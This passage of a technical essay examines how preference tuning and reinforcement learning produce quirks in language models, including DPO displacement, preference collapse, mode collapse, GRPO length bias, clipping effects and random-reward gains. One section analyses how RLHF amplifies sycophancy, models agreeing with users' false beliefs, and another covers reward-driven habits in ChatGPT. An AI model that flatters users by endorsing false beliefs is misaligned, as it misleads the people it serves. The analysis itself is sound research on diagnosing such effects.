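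*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes displacement to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the chosen ones. It argues that DPO doesn't reduce their gradients enough. If easy negatives are the main cause in a dataset, filtering out similar pairs would leave the harmful pairs in. Both accounts may be right for different data, since displacement requires both aligned gradients and a large gradient from the rejected response.

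### What a successful fix says about the labels

Displacement fits the definitions of both a data-driven and an objective-driven quirk, because it can be removed either by using pairs whose answers are less similar or by changing the loss, with the other held fixed. It is largely an interaction between the two, because it needs both pairs with similar answers and a loss that depends only on the difference between the answers' log-probabilities. Researchers have also reduced it without changing the pairs or the loss. Ren and Sutherland changed the starting model, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.

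If a quirk disappears after someone filters the data for dissimilar responses, the labels weren't necessarily biased. This filtering changes which responses the model trains on, but it doesn't correct any labels.

The filtered pairs may be useful under another loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings and found that DPO gave worse models when the gaps were small. But supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the small-gap pairs, after DPO on the rest, improved the model. A small rating gap doesn't mean the two texts are similar, but in either case a pair that does harm under DPO may be correctly labeled.

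To test for biased labels, a researcher can keep the responses and randomise the labels that might be biased. Razin and colleagues did this in the refusal experiment, where the reward model that broke ties could have scored the less firm of two refusals higher, creating a hidden bias towards compliance. The results were similar when they broke the ties at random, so biased tie-breaking labels can't explain the lost refusals.

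## Separate the learned reward from the optimiser

DPO learns the reward and the policy in a single step, so a researcher has to vary the pairs or the loss and infer what each contributed. Training with a reward model has two stages that a researcher can examine separately. The reward model may give higher scores to answers with the quirk, or the optimiser may make the quirk more common than those scores justify. Here, "optimiser" means both the objective (high reward with a KL penalty) and the algorithm that maximises it, such as PPO or GRPO. The objective may have an optimum that nobody wanted, or the algorithm may fail to reach the optimum.

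### Selecting answers without training

An audit with rewritten pairs shows which features a reward model prefers, and best-of-N selection shows how that preference affects the starting model's own answers. For each prompt, the starting model writes N answers and the researcher keeps the one with the highest reward. No weights change, so if the quirk becomes more common among the kept answers, the reward caused the increase.

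Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers contain a list. If the reward is unrelated to lists, 20% of the selected answers will contain one, whatever N is. If every answer with a list outscores every answer without one, the share is $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

The researcher then compares the selected answers with the trained model's answers at the same average reward. More lists in the trained model's answers would suggest that training added something. It wouldn't prove that the algorithm caused the difference, because selection can only pick from what the starting model already writes. If the reward keeps rising with the number of headings, training could lead the model to write 80 headings in an answer, but selection won't find an answer like that if the starting model never writes one.

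A researcher can also estimate the optimal policy directly by weighting each sampled answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising an answer's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by about 22,000, so one or two answers can determine the estimate.

### The oracle test

In the oracle test, a theorist assumes a perfect reward and works out how the optimal policy would behave. Any distortion that remains can't come from errors in the reward model.

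Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, assume a reward that reproduces the raters' choice probabilities exactly. For two answers A and B, the optimal policy derived earlier then has the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

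If 70% of people prefer A, the last ratio is 7/3. If the starting model already gives A 80%, its odds are 4. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal odds are $4 \times 7/3 = 9.3$, so A gets about 90%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference ratio goes to the tenth power and A gets more than 99.9%. The table gives the optimal share for A with other starting models and the same 70% preference:

| Starting model's share for A | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
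|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.3% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 99.98% |
| 20% | 36.8% | 99.92% |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the raters' split only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. If it gave the majority's preferred answer 20% of the time, that answer remains the less common one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the starting model hardly matters, and the exponent makes the policy give an answer preferred by 70% of raters almost every time. With no KL penalty, the policy would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

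Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that replacing the KL divergence with other common divergences doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but doesn't change the optimum. DPO has the same optimum, so the calculation applies to it too.

### Whether preference collapse is a bias

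Xiao and colleagues want a model to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always recommended the majority's dish would mislead the chain about how its customers' preferences are divided.

For a mathematics problem, the same behaviour is desirable. If 70% of raters pick the correct solution, a model that gave the wrong solution 30% of the time would be reproducing the raters' mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward difference in both cases because it doesn't distinguish a difference in taste from an error. Maximising reward isn't meant to reproduce proportions, so whether the result counts as a bias depends on what the developers wanted. When diagnosing a quirk, it helps to say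 whether it is "enlarged" relative to the raters' votes, the starting model or the optimum.

The paper's experiments are weaker evidence of collapse than the formula. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and found that the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length are the reason, since longer texts have much lower probabilities. But a model can recommend tea in thousands of wordings, so the odds between one wording about tea and one about coffee are weak evidence of how often it recommends each drink.

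Their remedy removes the reference model from the training objective and rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. In its pure form, it failed badly on a small model, OPT-1.3B. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2,344 instead of 7, and the output was often not natural language. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reference model had been keeping the trained model from producing them.

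A modified version keeps the reference model's influence on unlikely responses. On Llama 2 7B at $\beta = 1$, it reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. The change was meant to correct one bias of the optimiser, but it seems to have made answers longer and less varied. Average length rose from 108 tokens to 254, close to an apparent limit of 256, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The experiments don't test the effect of a small $\beta$, because Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by $\beta$ before computing the preferences that the policy should match.

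They justify that step by suggesting that $\beta$ can correct a badly scaled reward. But if a reward model has overfitted and exaggerates differences, $\beta$ must be above 1 to correct this, and a value of 0.1 multiplies the exaggeration by ten.

### Why tuned models give less varied answers

Mode collapse is a related quirk in which a model keeps giving the same few answers to a prompt that has many good ones. Asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee, it may tell nearly the same joke each time. One published explanation is the goal of training, and another is the labels.

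In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a narrow set of answers is often the optimum of the objective that developers set. If the starting model finds two answers equally likely, one has a reward higher by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.001, the optimal policy makes that answer $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. If the rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps the starting model's odds at any $\beta$, so a rare correct answer stays rare compared with a common one.

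The second result is that, among equally rewarded answers, the optimum is exactly as varied as the starting model. The goal therefore can't explain any narrowing among those answers.

This kind of narrowing seems to have happened in their own experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. Unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, these runs went past the optimum, and any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction.

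A simplified calculation shows how an algorithm can do this even with a fair reward. Plain gradient ascent on expected reward changes an answer's logit in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model writes "1" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and something invalid with probability 0.2, and that valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the logit of "1" rises by $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and the logit of "2" by $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The more common answer gains on the other although both earn the same reward. The KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the starting model's, but only weakly when $\beta$ is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to maximising expected reward, and describes the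 KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the goal by adding a bonus for rare answers. Every answer above a quality threshold gets a reward that exactly cancels the starting model's preference among those answers. With the bonus, the model learned to write 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs.

On open-ended prompts, variety can appear to fall, rise or stay about the same, depending on how one measures it. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained on user conversations with ordinary GRPO, a variety score based on meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while one based on word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

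### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the labels. They argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters favour typical answers even when others are equally good. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a model that has had no tuning, and write the reward as

$$\text{reward} = \text{true quality} + \alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

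leaving out a term that depends only on the prompt. Among answers of equal true quality, the optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5. If the starting model gives one joke a probability of 80% and another 20%, the odds rise from 4 to 8 and the first joke's probability rises to 89%. When $\alpha$ is zero, the exponent is 1 and the distribution doesn't narrow, which agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards.

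This is a different kind of oracle test. Xiao and colleagues assume that the reward represents people's preferences correctly and find a distortion in the goal, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and find that it passes on a bias in them. Both effects can occur in the same training run, and Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as making the algorithmic causes worse.

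The estimates of $\alpha$ come from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, and the more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which untuned model supplied the probabilities. Even with correctness matched, the more typical responses may have been clearer or better organised, so the preference for them may be partly deserved.

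These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for the optimum, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total. For a 200-token answer, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average corresponds to $0.57/200 = 0.00285$ on the total. If the helpfulness ratings are on the same scale as the reward, the exponent at $\beta = 0.1$ is about 1.03 for a 200-token answer and 6.7 for a one-token answer. The measured bias should therefore narrow the choice among very short answers much more than among stories or poems.

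Measurements at each stage of training also suggest causes other than preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. The model scored 45.4% before any tuning, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the drop happened before the model saw any preference labels. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can leave answers either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

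Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after its remedy, a prompt requesting five jokes with a probability for each instead of a single joke. With this prompt, Tülu 3 still scored about 30% after DPO, nearly three times its score with an ordinary prompt. The tuned model could still produce varied answers, but this doesn't show why it stopped doing so by default, since the prompt might work whatever the cause.

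Correcting the reward has the same limitation. Subtracting $c\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward changes the exponent to $1 + (\alpha - c)/\beta$. Any positive $c$ makes the optimal answers more varied, whether or not the raters were biased. GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus sets $c = \beta$ for good answers, so its success doesn't show whether the labels were fair. To test the labels, a researcher could have raters compare familiar and unfamiliar wordings of the same answer, then train with the same algorithm on labels that show no preference between the two wordings.

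### When optimisation increases sycophancy

For sycophancy, there is a formula that connects the reward to the direction of the change. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. With $\beta$ defined as before (theirs is the inverse), the optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by

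$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than the others. If $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and non-agreeing answers, the rate of agreement changes by $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z(x)$. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, $p = 0$ and the rate of agreement at the optimum is also zero, even if the reward strongly favours agreement.

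When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, only the average rewards matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average. Strong optimisation can reverse this. Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with the user, all with a reward of 1, and the other half correct the user. Of the corrections, 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3, for an average of 0.3. At $\beta = 10$, the optimal rate of agreement rises slightly, to 52%. At $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to 15%, because the optimal model strongly favours the corrections with a reward of 3. Someone who audits only the average rewards could therefore predict the wrong direction.

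Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average. If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward gap can have the opposite sign to the average log-odds.

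Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this, and a comparison with independent raters would test it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress during rating may be another source of shared bias, but this is also untested.

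### Testing the sign of the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

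Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. Correction scored higher on most prompts. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. A reward model that gave higher scores to confident, encouraging prose, regardless of whether it agreed with the user, could show the same gap.

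They then used best-of-N selection with a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Some success was expected because the same reward defined the groups and chose the answers. But the reward gap was measured on answers that other models wrote under explicit instructions, and it still predicted the direction of the change in answers that Llama wrote without those instructions.

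There is less evidence about training. The same Llama model was more sycophantic after PPO than before it, but this was an existing public model, not one that Shapira and colleagues had trained on the rewards they measured. Those rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so predicting an overall rise in sycophancy would also require knowing the size of the reward gap and the starting rate of agreement on each prompt.

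Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but doesn't create one, so the source must be the reward. This is true of the optimal policy, but the runs that collapsed to a single number suggest that a real algorithm can also favour one of two equally rewarded answers. To separate the reward's effect on sycophancy from the algorithm's, a researcher would train on a reward with a known gap and compare the result with best-of-N selection under the same reward.

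They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising, a penalty of $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ on agreeing answers whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. This penalty returns the optimal rate of agreement to its starting value, but they did not test it in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which users and models often express only indirectly.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

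OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such an investigation in a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors. This usage increased again with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's personalities, called Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. This alone didn't show that training was responsible, because Nerdy's instructions called for playful language and may have prompted some of the mentions directly.

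OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, to see whether those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher rewards than those that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Comparing answers to the same task removes differences between tasks, but the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways. The percentage also doesn't show how much higher the rewards were.

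The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the mentions occurred without them. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the instructions during training and found that both grew by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from one condition to the other. A second cause acting in both conditions could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't describe a run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

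The habit could also spread through reused outputs, because developers put some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning into later supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Someone who investigated only GPT-5.5 might therefore trace the habit to its fine-tuning examples and miss the reward that led to them.

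OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. The drop shows how much the personality contributed to mentions when people used the product, but it doesn't show the effect of training, because it could have happened without any change to the model's weights. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

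For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. Making both changes is a sensible way to get rid of a habit, but it leaves their separate effects unknown. Two more training runs, each with only one of the changes, would show how much the reward and the reused text each contributed.

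## Train with rewards that do not favour the quirk

The most direct way to test whether the training objective causes a quirk is to train with a reward that doesn't favour the quirk. If the quirk grows anyway, the training algorithm is a plausible cause, along with the starting model and the training questions.

One such reward checks only whether an answer is correct. It gives no credit for length itself, but it can still favour longer answers if they are correct more often. Before training, an experimenter should therefore sample several answers per question from the starting model and compare the lengths of the right and wrong ones. The alternative is a reward or label that carries no information, such as a coin flip.

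### How GRPO treats long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then divides the response's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain how this can lengthen wrong answers. At an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, training favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

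The simplified stopping model from the DPO calculation shows how these weights affect length. A response now changes the logit of stopping in proportion to its advantage times $1 - p\,|y|$, where $p$ is again the chance of stopping at each token. The table uses the example of two wrong answers, each with an advantage of −1, from a model whose answers average 1,000 tokens, so $p = 0.001$. A negative number in the table makes stopping less likely.

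| | 100-token wrong answer | 1,900-token wrong answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| With the division | −0.009 | +0.0005 | −0.0085 |

The two answers cancel out without the division. Dividing gives the short answer far more influence than the long one, and wrong answers get longer. Two correct answers of these lengths would give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

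The advantages for one question always sum to zero. So if right and wrong answers have the same lengths, and the model decides when to stop in the same way in both, their effects cancel and the division doesn't change the average length. The bias appears only if the model can detect a difference between right and wrong attempts partway through, such as signs of confusion in a failing attempt.

### What removing the division did

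Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each on competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, but this growth was smaller under Dr. GRPO. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's. The researchers describe no matching change in correct answers, which GRPO's division by answer length should have shortened.

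The difference in total length was similar for a small Llama model that had extra pretraining on mathematics. These results suggest that the correction removes part of the growth in length. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, such as longer reasoning succeeding more often.

However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The second division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It multiplies the advantages by about 4 when one answer in 16 is correct, compared with 2 when half are correct. Removing it could also affect length, and a third run that removes only the division by length would separate the two effects.

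You can't always tell from an algorithm's name whether its loss is divided by response length. PPO's formula sums over tokens, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source code bases they checked divided the PPO loss by response length. They suspect the practice comes from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless. Reading the code first would show whether a PPO implementation can serve as a comparison without the division.

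*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) kept the standard deviation in place and compared GRPO's average over each answer with an average over all the tokens in a group, which gives every token equal weight. GRPO's version left incorrect answers much longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but GRPO's version trained stably on a model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers.

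Nohara and colleagues trace the difference to how much answers to the same question vary in length. The standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the other model. In the stopping calculation, the bias grows roughly with the square of this ratio, so it would be about six times as strong in the base model. The difference comes from an interaction between the loss and the starting model.

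They also found that an implementation detail, the number of updates per batch of answers, could reverse the trend. When they collected answers to 512 questions at a time and made updates on 32 questions at a time, the base model's answers got shorter and its scores fell. When they made only one update per batch, its answers got longer. They suggest that the repeated updates widened a mismatch between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software computed.

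Training without wrong answers is another way to test their role. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The paper compared a method that only raised the probability of the model's own correct answers with one that also lowered the probability of its incorrect ones. Under the first method, correct answers stayed roughly constant in length, and incorrect answers were about as long. Under the second, incorrect answers first got shorter and then much longer, as they did under GRPO.

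Training on wrong answers therefore seems to contribute to the growth, but the two models also differed in skill. The model trained only on correct answers solved 54% of the test problems, and the other solved 66%. A better model's remaining mistakes tend to come from harder problems, which may lead to longer attempts. Tracking the same questions throughout training would avoid this. Correct answers also got slightly longer under GRPO, although the division should shorten them, so something else was probably adding length.

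### How the questions set the direction

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the direction of the bias depends on accuracy. When most answers are correct, the push towards short correct answers should outweigh the push towards long wrong ones, and when most are wrong, the reverse should hold. They think the overall effect in GRPO is "not very significant" because the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance in each update.

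The stopping calculation can reconcile these two claims. If a share $q$ of the answers to a question is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. The two groups have equal and opposite totals. If the model can adjust its stopping separately in right and wrong attempts, and both start with the same spread of lengths, small updates shorten the right ones and lengthen the wrong ones by equal amounts. The average length then changes in proportion to

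$$(1-2q)\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

This value is +0.22 when a quarter of the answers are correct, zero when half are, and −0.22 when three quarters are. A bias in the loss can therefore lengthen answers on one set of questions and shorten them on another. It can also change direction as the model improves during training.

Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, found this pattern on geometry problems with diagrams. They sorted the problems by how often a Qwen2.5-VL model solved them in eight attempts. Training with GRPO on only the hard problems, solved at most 25% of the time, made answers significantly longer and barely improved accuracy. Training on only the easy ones, solved at least 75% of the time, made answers shorter and improved accuracy.

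Xiao, Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the division by length. But hard problems may also need longer reasoning, in which case the reward itself would favour longer answers on them. Repeating both runs without the division would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

The hardest and easiest questions have no effect through the advantages, which are all zero when every answer to a question is right or every answer is wrong. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two common training sets and found that only 46.9% and 27.1% of the problems had both right and wrong answers. If length doesn't change on a set of nearly impossible questions, the loss could still be biased, because there may have been almost no training signal. Mu and colleagues add that ties are rare when a reward model gives continuous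 scores, so in preference tuning nearly every prompt can affect length.

### Why GSPO can shorten answers

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. It keeps the division by length, and Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is stronger than in GRPO. Clipping a whole response removes many tokens from the update at once. Developers also commonly set GSPO's clipping range wider above the old probability than below it, so clipping removes more incorrect responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

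In one comparison, researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with the GRPO and GSPO losses separately, keeping the other conditions the same. Its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The reward wasn't entirely neutral about length, since it subtracted up to 0.3 points from answers close to the length limit. But this penalty applied to both runs, so it can't by itself explain why their lengths moved in opposite directions, and the loss must have mattered.

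The length of the model's answers also depended on the training data. GSPO shortened them when the researchers trained the model on one set of science and mathematics questions, but lengthened them when they added a second set. The researchers attribute the increase to the added problems needing more complex reasoning. Their explanation makes the reward the cause, whereas Xiao, Gan and colleagues attributed a similar pattern to the division.

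The corrected loss, LUSPO, multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels the division by length. It prevented the collapse in length seen with GSPO. This supports the paper's explanation, but measuring how much the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers contributed would require a run that also equalised the clipping.

### Coin-flip labels under DPO

DPO needs labels instead of a correctness score, and the most neutral labels are coin flips. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $m = \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_1) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_2)$. With equal chances of either response winning, the expected loss is

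$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $m$ is zero and so is the derivative. The two possible labels would change the model by equal amounts in opposite directions, whatever the lengths of the responses. The expected gradient of the whole loss is therefore zero at the start.

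The expected loss is also lowest at $m = 0$, where it is 0.693, and rises to 0.813 at $m = 1$ or $m = -1$. If training moves the two log-ratios apart, the average update moves them back toward each other.

The reference model shares the lowest expected loss with any model that raises or lowers both log-ratios in each pair by the same amount, so probability can still move to responses outside the data. By the earlier calculation for neutral labels, the loss would also favour longer answers if noise in training lowered the probability of most tokens. A consistent increase in length across many coin-flip runs would be good evidence of such an effect, because the labels and the expected first step would both be neutral.

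### Random rewards and clipping

In GRPO, random rewards also give an expected update of zero if clipping never takes effect, because the advantages average zero and don't depend on the response. This holds throughout training, so small random changes can build up. DPO's coin-flip loss pulls the log-ratios back together after a chance movement, but GRPO with random rewards has no such pull unless the developer includes a KL penalty.

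Clipping adds a systematic change in entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the upper and lower limits separately. If the upper limit is a 20% relative increase, a token at probability 0.95 can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1, while a rare token reaches it after a tiny absolute increase. The upper limit therefore mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more common, which lowers entropy, while the lower limit mostly stops them from becoming rarer, which raises entropy.

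When both limits were 20%, the upper one had the larger effect. Entropy fell when Park, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with three seeds. It also fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the effect isn't specific to one model family. The effect does depend on the model strongly favouring some next tokens over others. In a model with untrained weights, whose predictions were close to uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

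They also measured the effect of clipping in a single update, this time with real rewards. They copied a model and its optimizer after one training step, then varied only the clipping in the next step. Clipping only at the lower limit raised entropy by 0.00054, and clipping only at the upper limit lowered it by 0.00157. Using both limits lowered it by 0.00094, close to the sum of the separate effects. An experimenter could use the same design to study length or formatting, with many small updates to make the difference measurable.

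Falling entropy could strengthen a habit that no reward favours, whereas preference collapse starts from a preference among the raters. If a model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers, falling entropy might raise that to 90% by concentrating probability on the model's most common choices. A random-reward control should therefore measure entropy and include a run with clipping turned off.

Entropy can still change when clipping is turned off. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with two possible answers and no clipping, small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

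Random rewards also can't reveal every bias in an algorithm. GRPO's division by answer length lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones because their advantages have opposite signs. Random rewards treat right and wrong answers the same on average, so the effect disappears. GRPO may therefore still lengthen answers under real rewards even if length stays constant under random ones.

### Why random rewards raised some scores

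Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training that had produced a large gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with and without clipping, to test whether clipping explains the gain. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that, with their settings, the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction. Scores often rose without clipping, so it isn't necessary for the gains, and training with it sometimes lowered scores. Clipping does lower entropy, however.

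Lower entropy doesn't explain the gains either, since scores could improve while entropy rose. However, removing clipping can make training unstable. A Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, then collapsed at around step 150 as its gradients exploded.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the improvement doesn't come from contamination, where a model has already seen the test problems, because the Llama model improved while a smaller Qwen model that may have seen the problems did not. But they report signs of contamination in the models from which that Llama model derives, so it may have improved by using memorised answers.

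Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ before scaling. With random rewards, the correct answers lose all of this advantage on average. For 16 answers, the loss falls from 4 when 8 are correct to 1.75 when 14 are.

This can explain why scores fluctuate less in stronger models, but not why they rise. If the whole amount is lost on average, there is no average push towards correct answers, whether the model is strong or weak. The amount lost is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are correct, so it is as small for a very weak model as for a strong one.

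In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that contamination isn't the full explanation. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained OLMo 2 7B on them from checkpoints saved at different stages of its original training. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewards for correct answers raised this by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. The next checkpoint, from early in "mid-training" (a stage with more curated and task-focused data), started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

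That average comes mostly from four of the eight runs, which finished between 59% and 77.5%. The average change under random rewards also varied across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points at only three of them. These results fit a criticism that Chen and colleagues attribute to Oertell and colleagues: random rewards don't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

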